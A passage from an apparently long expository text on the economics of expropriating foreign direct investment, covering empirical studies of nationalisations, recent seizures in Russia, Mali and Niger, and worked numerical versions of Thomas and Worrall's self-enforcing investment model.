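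Later work on resources supports the opportunist account. Hajzler and Rosborough found that takings in 1990–2014 broadly followed world mineral and energy prices. The best-known study of oil, *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), covers nationalisations worldwide between 1960 and 2006. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found that governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak. Both effects remained after they controlled for permanent differences between countries, such as some always being quicker to nationalise. They attribute this pattern to the commitment problem. Nationalisation wastes some of the oil's value because the state company is less efficient, but the government will still seize the wells if the price rises far enough.

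Mining contracts increase the temptation to expropriate. Hajzler notes that royalties often depend on output or sales, so when the price rises, the company's profit grows faster than the government's receipts. The copper mine has sales of 30 a year, costs 10 to run and pays a royalty of 5, which is a sixth of its sales and a quarter of its operating profit. If the copper price doubles, sales rise to 60 and operating profit to 50. The royalty doubles to 10 but falls to a fifth of operating profit, while the company's share rises from 15 to 40. A tax on profits or a royalty rate that rises with the price would avoid this.

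Desperation still seems to influence which countries expropriate. Andersson compared 64 developing countries in 1968–79 and found that governments took foreign firms less often where the economy was growing faster and where exports were less concentrated in a few commodities. He concluded that a shortage of foreign currency did more to determine who nationalised than fear of losing future investment did. This is compatible with the evidence on prices, because the high oil price that gave Venezuela or Libya a reason to expropriate in 1974 also drained the reserves of oil importers, which had foreign-owned banks and plantations to seize. World totals of expropriations combine oil exporters and importers, so they don't show these separate effects.

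### Why risky countries attract mining investment

Hajzler compared foreign investment in 42 developing countries and found that resources made up an average of 35 per cent of the stock of foreign investment in countries that had recently expropriated, against 16 per cent in countries that had not. This is surprising, because one would expect mining companies to avoid countries that seize mines. Differences in resource wealth don't explain the gap, since resources contributed a similar share of output in both groups.

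He answers that governments can compensate companies for the risk by selling them ore cheaply. In most industries a company buys its labour and materials at market prices, so a poor government that wants to attract it has to offer money. In mining, the government owns the main input and can lower its price instead. The copper mine costs 100 to build, and its future operating profits are worth 200, so a company sure of keeping the mine would accept royalties worth up to 100. If the company sees a one in four chance that the state will seize the mine on opening day, it needs profits worth 133 if it keeps the mine, so it will accept royalties of at most 67. At a one in two chance it needs the full 200 and will build only if the ore is free. A factory that costs 100 and earns profits worth 110 is not worth building even at a one in ten risk, because its expected profits fall to 99.

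Offering foreign investors cheap ore can benefit the host country as well. In Hajzler's model, a high-risk country has far too little capital because investors are wary of it. Extra capital is so valuable there that the government gains by giving away mineral rights to attract it, even though it knows it may seize the mine later. A moderately safe country does better to keep foreigners out of mining. Its main risk is that a sudden rise in mineral prices will make seizure too tempting to resist, and it can remove most of that risk by giving the mineral rights to its own citizens.

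Hajzler had little direct evidence on prices, because governments and companies usually keep mining contracts secret. But the theory can explain why some countries repeatedly attract foreign investors and then seize their assets. Bolivia took over Standard Oil's business in 1937, gave concessions to Gulf Oil in the 1960s, seized those in 1969, let foreign companies in again and then took over their oil and gas interests in 2006. Venezuela charged some oil companies a royalty of only 1 per cent in the 1990s and expropriated several of them in the following decade. Investors may have expected another seizure at some point and insisted on terms that would repay them before it came. Those terms then give the next government a grievance, as Kennecott's and Anaconda's "excessive" profits did in Chile.

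### Corruption

A government might also sell ore cheaply because the company has bribed the minister. Hajzler and Rosborough tested whether corruption makes expropriation more likely. They used two indices from the PRS Group, a firm that rates political risk. The first is a 12-point scale of investment risk, which covers how badly a country enforces foreign investors' contracts and whether it delays payments or restricts them from taking profits out of the country. The second is a 6-point scale of corruption, mainly at high levels of government. They related both to the number of takings in each five-year period from 1990 to 2014, controlling for income, trade, democracy and the amount of foreign investment.

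Corruption by itself made no difference. Countries that expropriated had an average corruption score of 3.65, and those that didn't averaged 3.67. But weaker protection for investors was associated with more expropriations where corruption was above average, while the study found no reliable connection where it was below average. In the study's fullest model, each additional point of investment risk is associated with nearly twice as many expropriations in a country that scores 5 out of 6 for corruption.

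They think this is because citizens suspect corruption when they can't see what the government agreed with a company but can see that the country receives little. A new government can then cancel the contract as corrupt. Guinea did so in April 2014, when it took back iron-ore rights from the mining company BSGR amid allegations that the company had bribed people close to the country's former dictator to get them. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that corrupt officials threaten to expropriate companies in order to extract bribes and sometimes carry out the threat. A rating of how corrupt a country appears isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

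### Russia and the Sahel

Russia had already pushed Shell into giving up control of the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project in the 2000s, by revoking key licences after Shell refused to sell. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it moved Sakhalin-2 to a new Russian company by presidential decree in June, and Shell lost its remaining 27.5 per cent. In October the government did the same with Sakhalin-1, where ExxonMobil held 30 per cent. In April 2023 another decree allowed the state to take "temporary" control of businesses from countries it considered unfriendly. The government used it first on the power plants of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July it took control of Danone's dairies and Carlsberg's breweries, and both companies sold out to Russian buyers in 2024. Companies that left without waiting for a decree also lost most of their money. From October 2024 the government required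 them to sell at no more than 40 per cent of market value and demanded a payment to the state budget worth another 35 per cent.

Russia presented its 2023 decree allowing seizures of foreign assets as retaliation for Western governments' freezing of much of its central bank's reserves. Western companies were also leaving in large numbers, so Russia had little future investment from them to lose. These circumstances explain the seizures better than a boom or a slump does.

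The military governments of Mali and Niger, in the Sahel, moved against foreign mines while prices were high. Mali adopted a mining law in 2023 that increased the state's share, and demanded that existing mines accept it. Barrick, a Canadian company that owned 80 per cent of the huge Loulo-Gounkoto gold mine, resisted. The government detained several Barrick employees, blocked the company's exports and seized about three tonnes of its gold, and Barrick stopped production in January 2025. That June a Malian court put the mine under a temporary administrator. In November 2025 Barrick announced a settlement under which Mali would drop the charges and return control of the mine.

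Niger completed its takeover. Its army seized power in July 2023, and within months uranium reached its highest price since 2007. In December 2024 Orano, a nuclear fuel company controlled by the French state, said it had lost operational control of Somaïr, a uranium mine in which it held 63 per cent. Niger nationalised the mine in June 2025, and at the end of November the government said it would sell the uranium on the world market. Under Kobrin's rules this counts as one act, while Mali's seizure would probably not count because Barrick kept its shares throughout.

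## A model of investment with no enforcer but the threat to stop investing

Russia had little future Western investment to lose when it seized breweries and power plants in 2023, but a company that still plans to invest in a country can threaten not to. In a model circulated in 1990 and published in 1994, the economists Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out how much investment this threat can protect without a court, treaty or home government behind it.

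The earlier example of a plant whose machinery wears out every year also relied on the threat to stop investing, but its terms were the same every year. Thomas and Worrall let the two sides agree on any schedule of investments and payments, including one that depends on how earlier years turned out, and looked for the schedule that suits the company best. Under that schedule, the company invests little at first and the host waits years for its first payment, even though the project never changes.

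### The rules

Each year, the company first decides how much to invest, *I*, which may be nothing. A random state of the world, *s*, then occurs, such as a high or low price for the product. The investment and the state determine the year's output, *r*(*I*; *s*). The host sees the output and either takes an agreed payment, *t*ₛ, and leaves the rest to the company, or keeps everything. The capital wears out by the end of the year. Each state has the same probability every year, regardless of what happened before.

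The host cannot run the project without the company's technology and managers, and no outsider helps either side. The company has many other projects, so it cares only about its average profit. In the basic version, the host also cares only about its average payoff, which is reasonable if the project is small compared with the national economy. Both sides discount the future by the same factor, δ.

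The company never invests in the host country again if the host ever keeps everything, and the host seizes whatever the project produces if the company ever departs from the agreed investment. Each threat makes sense given the other, since a company that expects seizure should stay away and a host that expects no more investment should seize what it can. But both would do better by resuming cooperation after a breach, so there is reason to doubt that they would carry out the threats.

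Now take the host's decision after it has seen the output. Let *V*ₛ be everything the host expects to receive from next year onwards, valued at the start of next year, if this year's state was *s*. Honouring the agreement gives it the payment now and this future income, which is worth δ*V*ₛ today. Seizing gives it the whole output now and nothing afterwards. The host therefore honours the agreement only if

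*t*ₛ + δ*V*ₛ ≥ *r*(*I*; *s*).

This condition has to hold in every possible state, because the host decides whether to expropriate after it learns which state has occurred. The condition is hardest to satisfy in the best years, when there is the most to take.

The company has a constraint too, since it can walk away at the start of any year. Let *U*(*V*) be the most it can expect to earn from now on if the host has been promised a total of *V*. Whatever state occurs, the company will come back next year only if

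*U*(*V*ₛ) ≥ 0.

A company that expects to lose money over the rest of the relationship won't invest more, however well it did in the past. The host knows this, so a promise of further investment that would leave the company with a loss won't deter the host from expropriating.

One more condition links each year to the next. If the company promised the host *V* at the start of this year, the average of *t*ₛ + δ*V*ₛ over the possible states must be at least *V*. So *V* works like the balance of a debt to the host. The company can pay some of it this year and carry the rest forward, but it can't write any of it off. The company chooses the investment, the payments *t*ₛ and the new balances *V*ₛ that give it the highest expected profit, subject to these conditions and to the rule that neither side can take more than the year's output.

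### Why the host waits for its money

Thomas and Worrall illustrate the model with a project that fails half the time. It produces nothing in a bad year and 4√*I* in a good year, so average output is 2√*I*. The efficient investment is 1, because at that level the last unit invested returns one unit on average. Average profit is then 2 − 1 = 1 a year. If δ is 7/8, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 14 per cent, a profit of 1 a year for ever is worth 8.

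The company could first offer a fixed agreement, with the same investment *I* every year and the same payment *t* to the host in every good year. The host's expected payment is half of *t* a year, which is worth 4*t* in total. In a good year, the host can keep the agreement and receive *t* + (7/8) × 4*t*, or 4.5*t*, or it can seize output worth 4√*I*. The payment therefore has to be at least 0.89√*I*. The company does best to invest 0.60 a year and pay the host 0.69 in each good year. Its expected profit is then worth 4.84 in total, and the host's income is worth 2.77. Both would be better off with more investment if the host could promise not to seize the larger output.

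The company can do better by delaying the host's payments. It again starts by investing 0.60, but it pays the host nothing in the first good year and 0.89 instead of 0.69 in every later good year. At the outset the host is as well off as before, with an income worth 2.77. It also has no reason to seize the first good year's output of 3.11, because the future income it would give up is also worth 3.11. From then on the host has more to lose, so the company can safely raise its investment to the efficient level of 1. The company's expected profit rises from 4.84 to 5.15.

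A payment restrains the host only until the host receives it. A payment of 0.69 in the first good year helps to protect only that year's output. If the company instead carries the same amount forward with interest, the promised payment protects that year's output equally well and then protects the next year's too. A later paper, *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2018), describes delayed payment as a growing carrot for keeping to the agreement.

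Two things limit how far the company can defer its payments to the host. The host can't receive less than nothing in any year, so the company can't speed up the process by charging an entrance fee and repaying it later. The company must also remain willing to pay what it owes. If the balance grew without limit, it would eventually exceed everything the company could hope to earn by staying, and the company would leave instead of paying.

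### Three good years

The delayed agreement above held the host's income at 2.77 to make the comparison fair. A company that can dictate terms at the start will promise the host less and begin with a smaller investment. The host's constraint determines the path of investment.

As long as the company pays nothing, the host's balance *V* comes from two equally likely outcomes. After a bad year there was nothing to seize, so the balance stays at *V*. After a good year the balance must rise until waiting is worth as much to the host as the output it could have seized, 4√*I*. So *V* = ½δ*V* + ½ × 4√*I*, which gives

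4√*I* = (2 − δ)*V*.

With δ at 7/8, the largest safe investment is (0.28125*V*)², where *V* is the host's balance. Each good year multiplies the balance by (2 − δ)/δ, or 9/7. The balance therefore rises by 29 per cent, and investment, which is proportional to the square of the balance, rises by 65 per cent. The increases stop when the balance reaches 4/(2 − δ), or 3.56, because that is enough to protect an investment of 1.

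The company still has to choose where to start. If it starts low enough to need three good years before it reaches full investment, its expected profit is 3.76 + 2*V* − 0.554*V*², which is highest at *V* = 1.81. The table shows what happens from that starting point.

| Good years so far | Investment | Output if the year is good | Host receives if the year is good | Host's expected total | Company's expected total |
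|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.03 | 0 | 1.81 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 2.61 | 0 | 2.32 | 5.43 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.36 | 0.25 | 2.98 | 4.97 |
| 3 or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 3.56 | 4.44 |

The host gets its first payment, about 0.25, in the third good year, which on average is the sixth year of the project. After that it receives 0.89 in every good year. In each row the host is just willing to wait. In the first good year, for instance, it could seize 2.03. If it waits, it carries a balance of 2.32 into the next year, which is worth 7/8 as much now, or 2.03.

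Even though the company sets the terms, it gives the host about a quarter of the project's value, and it could not do better by offering less. With a balance of zero, the host would seize any output, so the company could invest nothing. Over at least part of the range from zero to 1.81, promising the host more also leaves the company better off, because it can safely invest more. The company doesn't start at the efficient investment level of 1, because investing that much from the first year would mean promising the host 3.56 at once and keeping only 4.44 instead of 5.57.

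The total falls from 8 to 7.38 because investment starts slowly. If a court could enforce the agreement, the company would invest 1 from the beginning and keep the whole 8. Without enforcement, the company gets 2.43 less. The host receives 1.81 of that, and the other 0.62 is the fall in the total.

Investment never falls, even after a long run of bad years. The company does not cut the host's balance after a few failures, because the host would lose more than the company gained. If they moved from the third row of the table back to the second, the host would lose 0.66 and the company would gain only 0.46, because a host with less to look forward to can be trusted with less capital. More importantly, the host left last year's output alone because it had been promised that balance, and it would not have done so if it expected the company to shrink the balance later. Thomas and Worrall call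 this a ratchet because the host's prospects and the company's investment can rise or stay the same but never fall.

With more than two possible states, a very good year moves the ratchet further than a fairly good one, because the host is more tempted to expropriate and the company has to promise it more. The larger promise then supports more investment, so both investment and payments to the host should rise after booms. Thomas and Worrall mention a rival view from the political scientist P. King, who argued that governments stay in office by delivering steady income growth and so prefer revenue that offsets the business cycle. King found some support for this in Jamaica's tax revenue from bauxite mining.

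A host that is short of money may be unwilling to wait so long for payment. When Thomas and Worrall assume that the host dislikes uneven income, the company may have to pay something from the start, and the payment can drop in a bad year, though it still grows on average. Investment still begins too low and never falls. Where the efficient level is attainable, investment approaches it but never reaches it. They could prove these results only for a host that is not too averse to risk.

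### How patient the two sides have to be

At δ = 7/8 the company eventually invests the efficient amount and still makes a profit. To find the lowest δ at which efficient investment can last, suppose the company gives up all its profit. It invests 1 every year, pays the host 2 in each good year and keeps the other 2, so it breaks even on average. The host receives an average of 1 a year, so honouring the agreement in a good year is worth 2 + δ/(1 − δ) to it. This is at least as much as the 4 it could seize if δ is 2/3 or higher. A δ of 2/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 50 per cent a year, so the requirement looks mild for a project that needs new capital every year.

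When δ is below 2/3, no division of the profit can protect the efficient investment. The most investment the two sides can sustain is then [2δ/(2 − δ)]². At δ = 5/8, for example, investment rises from 0.10 to 0.47 and then to 0.83 as good years accumulate. The company pays the host 1.10 in the second good year and 1.98 in every good year after that. From the third good year on, the host takes the entire profit and the company gets back only what it puts in. All of the company's gains come in the early years, and at the start it expects to gain only about 1.

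So an impatient host ends up with a larger share of a smaller project. The company can't protect its capital with distant promises when the host discounts them heavily, so it has to offer a larger part of each year's output. But the host's total income, valued at the start, is worth 0.91, about half of what it was at δ = 7/8.

Whether any investment survives at a very low δ depends on how productive the first units of capital are. In the example, the slope of √*I* is very steep near zero, so the first units are extremely productive and some investment takes place at any δ above zero. Thomas and Worrall show that if the return on each unit invested has an upper limit, nobody invests when δ is below a critical value. A project that can't start small faces a similar threshold. If the investor in the example could invest only 1 or nothing, a host with a δ of 5/8 would get no investment.

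These calculations treat the country as one person with a single δ, but a president who may be out of office next year might care much less about the future. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen 2011) adds elections to a model of this kind. Elections can encourage seizure, because a leader who is likely to lose has little reason to protect future investment, but they can also discourage it, because voters can punish a leader who drives investors away. In the model, more competition for office restrains a leader only if voters respond strongly enough to the leader's record. When voters respond less strongly, more competition makes seizure more likely. Data on mineral industries in 27 developing countries between 1960 and 2002 largely agreed with these predictions.

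### Vernon's bargain without Vernon's causes

In the table, the host's share of the project's remaining value rises from 24 per cent to 30, 38 and finally 44 per cent, while the company's expected profit falls at every step. Vernon observed the same shift but attributed it to immobile capital, falling uncertainty and local learning, all of which are absent from this model. The capital wears out every year, so the company starts each year with none in the country to lose. Everyone knows the odds from the beginning, and the host's engineers gain no new skills.

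In Thomas and Worrall's model, the host's share grows because the company has deferred paying it. The better terms that a government later demands were therefore part of the agreement from the start, and the company would breach it by refusing them. In Vernon's account, the host instead uses its new power to overturn terms that both sides had accepted.

An outsider therefore could not tell from a rising tax rate alone whether a bargain had decayed or gone according to plan. Investment is a better guide, because on the planned schedule it rises along with the host's share, while a company that sees its terms being overturned should stop investing. Chile fits the schedule poorly by this test. In 1955 its government had to lower taxes to get Anaconda to invest more, and in the following years Kennecott invested little because it expected to lose the mine.

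Thomas and Worrall had manufacturing in mind, which in 1978 made up about two-thirds of the stock of foreign direct investment in developing countries. Factories need new machines and models far more often than mines need new shafts. Many scholars doubted that Vernon's idea applied to manufacturing. Bennett and Sharpe, for example, had found that foreign car companies in Mexico gained bargaining power over time because local suppliers came to depend on them and lobbied for them. Thomas and Worrall reply that such influences would have to be especially strong to outweigh the general tendency of the host's returns to grow.

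Many governments offer new foreign companies a tax holiday, a period of little or no tax, which resembles the schedule in Thomas and Worrall's model. One explanation for tax holidays is that companies are easier to tax once they have paid the cost of setting up. Another is that a holiday signals that the country is productive. A productive country can afford to forgo taxes for a few years, but an unproductive one would later have to make up the lost revenue with taxes so high that the company would leave. In the model, a tax holiday arises without set-up costs or hidden information, because delayed taxes deter seizure better than early ones. The length of this holiday depends on how the years turn out, whereas real tax holidays usually end on a date set in advance.

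In the 1970s the Andean Pact, a trade bloc of South American countries, required new foreign firms to sell 51 per cent of their shares to local owners over 15 to 20 years. This too gave the host more over time. Companies sometimes invested in steps. Imperial Oil cancelled its tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced the National Energy Program, and later resumed it in six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," one of its executives said. The stages also gave the company time to see where oil prices were going, so it may not have been guarding against the government alone.

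When both sides follow the schedule, the host never seizes anything. A seizure means something happened that the schedule had not allowed for, such as an unexpectedly high price or a new government with a much lower δ.

### Beyond companies and countries

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proved a much more general version of the drift in the host's favour. It applies to any long relationship in which one party can break the current agreement and the other can only refuse to make a new one. If the temptation to break the agreement matters at all, every efficient agreement reaches, after a limited number of rounds, the terms that are best for the party that could break it. The initial balance of power affects only how long this takes. If the tempted party is strong at the start, it gets its best terms immediately, but if it is weak, the other side first collects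 most of the gains for a long time.

Ray applies this to jobs and loans. A new employee who could shirk works long hours for pay that barely makes up for the effort, then earns far more than that in later years. A borrower who could default starts with small loans and hands over nearly everything they bring in, then gets larger loans on better terms. The lender's income rises each round during the first phase and drops sharply when that phase ends, even though the value of all its future income falls throughout the phase.

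The company's average profit per year in the example follows a similar pattern. It is 0.76 before the first good year, then 0.88, 0.85 and, once the company invests the full amount, 0.56. A manager who looked only at yearly results would think the relationship was improving until the host began to collect. In Ray's setting, profit falls to zero, as it does in the example when δ is 5/8. When δ is 7/8, profit stops falling before it reaches zero because the host no longer needs a bigger share to keep its word.

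Thomas and Worrall's 2018 paper covers relationships in which both sides invest and either can break the agreement, as when a state builds the port and power line for a foreign company's smelter. There can again be a first phase in which one party consumes nothing while the terms move in its favour. During this phase, that party invests more than the efficient amount and the other invests less. The extra investment compensates the other party in advance, which the first party has no other way to do. Later the two settle into a steady arrangement in which both invest efficiently or both invest too little.

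Aguiar and Amador (2011) extended the approach to a whole economy, where each successive government can seize capital or refuse to repay the national debt. The penalty for either is losing access to foreign lenders and returning to high taxes and low investment. As in the simpler model, the lack of binding promises slows the growth of the capital stock, and domestic political conflict adds further changes over time.

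### Capital that lasts

So far, a host that broke its word got one year's output. If the machinery lasts, the host gets the machinery too. Thomas and Worrall model this by assuming that a fixed fraction *w* of the capital stock *K* wears out each year. At the end of the year (1 − *w*)*K* is left, and the company adds to it with new investment.

Suppose the host can't use the machinery but can sell it for what it is worth. Its constraint becomes

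*t*ₛ + δ*V*ₛ ≥ *r*(*K*; *s*) + (1 − *w*)*K*.

The last term, which is new, is present even in years when the project produces nothing, and it grows with every machine the company brings in. To install more capital safely, the company has to promise the host a larger future income, on top of what is needed to protect the larger output. If the host could run the machines itself, the right-hand side would be larger still.

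In the example, let δ be 7/8 again, but suppose half the machinery wears out each year. Durable machines are cheaper to use because half of them remain for the following year. Using one unit for a year costs 1 − (7/8) × ½, or 0.5625, so the efficient stock rises from 1 to 3.16. In a good year the project now produces 7.11, and the remaining machinery is worth another 1.58, so a host that breaks its word gets 8.69. To prevent this, the company must promise the host an income worth 7.73, which is 54 per cent of the project's total value of 14.22, compared with 44 per cent when the machinery lasted only a year.

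The company used to leave as soon as it expected a loss on future business. Now leaving means abandoning its machinery, so it stays unless the expected loss is larger than the machinery's value. The host can therefore eventually take the whole profit and part of the return that the company needed to justify buying the machines. This is Vernon's original mechanism, now combined with the delayed payments. A company that foresees it will demand enough profit in the early years to make up for what it will lose later.

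Capital still builds up step by step and never shrinks. In this model the company could install everything on the first day at no extra cost, but it holds back because the host doesn't yet have enough to lose. Economists usually explain such gradual growth by the cost of installing equipment quickly. In the long run the company only replaces what wears out, so its yearly investment settles at *w* times the stock.

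### One large investor or many small ones

Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz built two models of expropriation in the early 1980s. In the single-period model, the company protects itself by withholding managers instead of future capital. As Christensen summarises it, a host that seizes the plant loses the foreign managers and with them part of the output. The company invests only up to the point where that loss still outweighs the gain from seizure, so no seizures occur, but investment is too low. Thomas and Worrall object that the timing is rather forced, because the host has to decide whether to seize the plant before the company commits its managers to running it.

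Their other model also spans many periods and relies, like Thomas and Worrall's, on the threat to withhold future capital. But it has many investors, each too small to affect the outcome. None can offer the host payments that rise over time, or limit its own investment to reduce the host's temptation to expropriate. The host knows only that if it taxes too much, foreigners will stop investing.

Cole and English, in *Direct Investment*, also study small investors, but with capital that lasts. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, more investment makes expropriation less likely, whereas in Thomas and Worrall's model it makes the host more tempted to expropriate. Unlike a single large company, a small investor has no reason to consider how its own plant changes the host's behaviour towards other investors' plants. Cole and English find that total investment may be wrong as a result.

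When there are many investors, the threat also requires them to react to the seizure of a company they have no connection to. According to Schnitzer (1996), in *Expropriation and Control Rights*, Eaton and Gersovitz doubted that they would, and thought an embargo less likely after a seizure of direct investments than after a default on loans. Loans are much alike, but direct investments differ so widely that a company planning a textile factory may not care how the host treated an oil refinery.

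## When the threat to withhold future capital fails

The threat to stop investing deters a seizure only if the host would lose more from the missing investment than it would gain from the asset. An example with invented numbers shows how easily this comparison can reverse. A foreign-owned power plant will earn 10 a year forever. Under the deal, the host gets 4 of this, plus 3 a year from new projects that the company starts as long as relations are good. The host's discount factor, δ, is 0.9. If the host seizes the plant, the new projects stop. It keeps the full 10 for one year and then earns 6 a year, because it runs the plant less well than the company did.

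Keeping the deal is worth 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 to the host. Seizing the investment is worth 10 + 0.9 × 6/(1 − 0.9) = 64, so the host keeps the deal. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Keeping the deal | Seizing the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 70 | 64 |
| New projects have ended | 40 | 64 |
| Host can earn 8 a year alone | 70 | 82 |
| Government has a one in four chance of losing office each year | 21.5 | 22.5 |
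| Another investor takes over the new projects from next year | 70 | 91 |

### No more investment to lose

Once the new projects have ended, the host gets 4 a year under the deal but would get 6 a year from the plant without the company. Under the original assumptions, any δ of 0.75 or more was enough to prevent a seizure. Now no δ is enough, because a more patient host gives more weight to the later years in which it would be better off without the company.

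The threat can fail even if new projects continue, because at a δ of 0.9 they must bring the host at least 2.4 a year to deter it from seizing the plant. If the host knows that the projects will stop after five years, it does best to honour the deal for those five years and seize the plant in the sixth.

Learning has a similar effect even while new projects continue, because the host gains by seizing once it has learned enough to earn about 6.7 a year alone. Tomz and Wright point out that some of what a direct investor brings, such as training for local workers, stays in the country for good, while the company must keep supplying parts from its other factories or the time of its foreign managers. A company that mostly supplies training therefore loses its protection faster. In *When Governments Break Contracts*, the political scientist Rachel Wellhausen (2012) mentions the Korean firm Daewoo,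 which invested in an Uzbek textile company in the mid-1990s. Uzbekistan nationalised Daewoo's share after the textile company had reached a leading position in the country's cotton industry.

### Governments with little time left

A government may be less patient than the country it governs. Suppose ministers care only about what happens while they are in office, and have a one in four chance of losing office each year. Their effective δ is then 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and they gain slightly by seizing the plant. They gain from seizing it only if their annual chance of losing office is above one in six. A government that is certain to fall within the year compares only the immediate payoffs, 10 and 7.

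This assumes that the seizure doesn't affect the government's chances of survival. If voters would reward it, even a secure government may value the gain in support more than the margin of 6 that protects the company. Wellhausen notes in *The Shield of Nationality* that Slovak parties campaigned in the late 2000s on breaking energy contracts with German and Italian suppliers.

The cost of a seizure may also fall on the leader's successor. *The Politics of Compensation for Expropriation* (2013), an American doctoral dissertation, observes that leaders with short time horizons may break contracts for political gain, and that many governments nevertheless pay investors something afterwards. In Chile, Pinochet's junta settled with the companies that Allende had expropriated.

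### Replacement investors

A company can withhold only its own capital. If a rival takes over the new projects the year after the seizure, on the same terms, the host then gets 6 from the plant and 3 from the projects every year, and seizing is worth 91. The rival might well demand better terms from a government that has seized a plant, but even if the host's income from new projects fell from 3 to 1, seizing would still be worth 73.

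Only a long delay in resuming the projects protects the company. The host gains by seizing the plant if anyone will resume them within fifteen years, because with a discount factor δ of 0.9 it places little weight on investment lost in distant years.

A government that breaks its contract with one foreign investor can still attract others, because the breach can create an opportunity for them. Thailand fell into a dispute with the German investor in a toll road, and by the time an international tribunal ruled for the investor in 2009, the government had hired a Hong Kong company to finish the road. Armenia promised the Greek firm OTE a temporary monopoly when it bought the national telephone company in 1998. In 2004 the government forced OTE to renegotiate and helped a Lebanese-owned competitor enter the market.

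### Paying for its own projects

The host might also do without foreign investors by saving. In 1989 the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff used this possibility to argue that the threat of a lending boycott can't make a country repay its debts.

Suppose a country borrows from foreign banks in bad years and repays them in good years. This year is good, and the country owes 10. Next year will be bad, and the banks will lend it 8. The same pattern will then repeat. If the country defaults, nobody will lend to it again, but it can deposit the 10 in a foreign bank at 5 per cent interest. Next year it will have 10.5, so it can withdraw the 8 it would have borrowed and still have 2.5. It gets through bad years as well as before and is richer. As Tomz and Wright point out, a defaulter can do this as long as someone will accept its deposits, even if nobody will lend to it.

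Tomz and Wright describe several replies. Kletzer and Wright showed in 2000 that the threat of exclusion can still work if banks in the lending countries can't guarantee that they will repay money deposited with them. In 2001 Wright found conditions under which even competing banks would jointly shut out a defaulter. Amador argued in 2004 that leaders in unstable countries may be unwilling to save, since a successor could spend the money. By his argument, political instability makes default more tempting but also makes the boycott that follows harder to escape.

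Thomas and Worrall thought that their model escaped the objection because it concerns direct investment. A borrower that has saved enough can finance its own projects, but savings don't replace the technology and expertise that the company in their model supplies and the host can't get elsewhere. In the power plant example, if the host lacked only money, it could hire equally good engineers and managers, earn 10 a year alone, and value a seizure at 100. The gap between 10 and 6 reflects what it can't buy. If an independent contractor sold the same skills to anyone, the gap would close and the company would be as exposed as a lender.

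In another respect, lenders are better protected than direct investors, who have no equivalent of the cross-default clause. Thomas and Worrall point out that loan contracts often contain these clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on others, so a country can't easily default on one lender and stay in good standing with the others.

### Starting again after a seizure

So far the company itself has never returned after a seizure, although both sides would gain if it did. It could instead offer the host the original agreement again. A host that expects this offer has less to lose by seizing, because it would only go back to the start of the schedule, where investments are small and it has to wait before it receives any payment.

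Thomas and Worrall calculated how much this weakens the threat in an example without good and bad years. An investment of *I* produces √*I* every year. The efficient investment is ¼, which produces ½ and leaves a profit of ¼. If a seizure ends the relationship for good, the two sides can sustain this investment whenever δ is at least 0.5. When δ is exactly 0.5, the company must hand over the whole profit, which is worth ¼/(1 − δ) to the host, equal to the ½ it could seize. If the two sides start again after a seizure, the host gets both the ½ and a new agreement, so the lowest workable δ rises to √½, or about 0.71. The highest annual rate at which the host can discount the future and still be trusted therefore falls from 100 per cent to 41 per cent.

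The possibility of a new start also changes who gets the profit. The table shows the results of their formulas for δ = 0.9 when the company dictates the terms in both cases.

| | Seizure ends the relationship | They start again after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the first year | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Year in which investment becomes efficient | Sixth | Third |
| Company's total profit | 2.12 | 0.75 |
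| Host's total income | 0.32 | 1.61 |

When the two sides can start again, seizing the first year's output only delays the host's future payments by a year. If the company had promised the host only 0.32 in total, that delay would cost the host about 0.03, so it would seize almost any output. The company therefore has to promise about five times as much from the outset, and even then it can begin with only a very small investment. A more patient host doesn't solve the company's problem. As δ approaches 1, a company that could really leave for good would keep nearly all of the profit, but one that is known to come back has to give the host two-thirds of it.

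Compensation can make the company more willing to return while still leaving the host ahead. In the power plant example, a seizure takes the company's share of the plant's earnings, which is 6 a year and worth 60. If a payment would persuade the company to resume its new projects the year after the seizure, the host could pay up to 21, little more than a third of the company's loss, and be no worse off than if it had kept the deal.

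Some companies keep investing in countries they have accused of mistreating them. In *International Investment Law and Foreign Direct Reinvestment*, Wellhausen examined 729 public claims that investors brought against host states before international tribunals between 1990 and 2014. In at least 222 of them, or 31 per cent, the investor stayed in the country or came back. Only 14 of these cases involved an investor that had left completely during the dispute and later re-entered. In most of the others, the investor had apparently never left.

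Some of these investors may have stayed because they couldn't take their assets with them, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason. The share that stayed or returned was highest in oil and gas, where wells and pipelines can't move, but it was below average in mining, where assets are also hard to move, and above average in manufacturing. Many of the disputes were milder than a seizure, so the 31 per cent figure probably overstates how often companies return after losing everything.

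The company and the host can't negotiate away every consequence of a seizure. Tomz and Wright distinguish retaliation from loss of reputation. Investors don't know how much a government values future investment, and a seizure may convince them that the government values it very little. They then stay away because they expect to lose money, not because they want to punish the government, and they don't need to coordinate. An apology or a payment won't bring them back unless it changes their minds about the government.

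Defaults on government debt and expropriations of foreign companies came in separate waves during the twentieth century. Some models imply that they should happen together, because they assume that breaking one kind of promise reveals a government's attitude to all its promises. If so, doing both would harm a government's reputation no more than doing one. The separate waves suggest that investors draw narrower conclusions from a broken promise, and that a government can lose the trust of some investors and still do business with others.

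### The boycott of Mexican oil

In March 1938, after a dispute over wages, Mexico expropriated its foreign oil companies, including subsidiaries of Royal Dutch Shell and Standard Oil of New Jersey. The companies responded with a boycott. They refused to buy or ship Mexican oil, threatened to sue other buyers for handling stolen property, and pressed manufacturers not to sell Mexico equipment.

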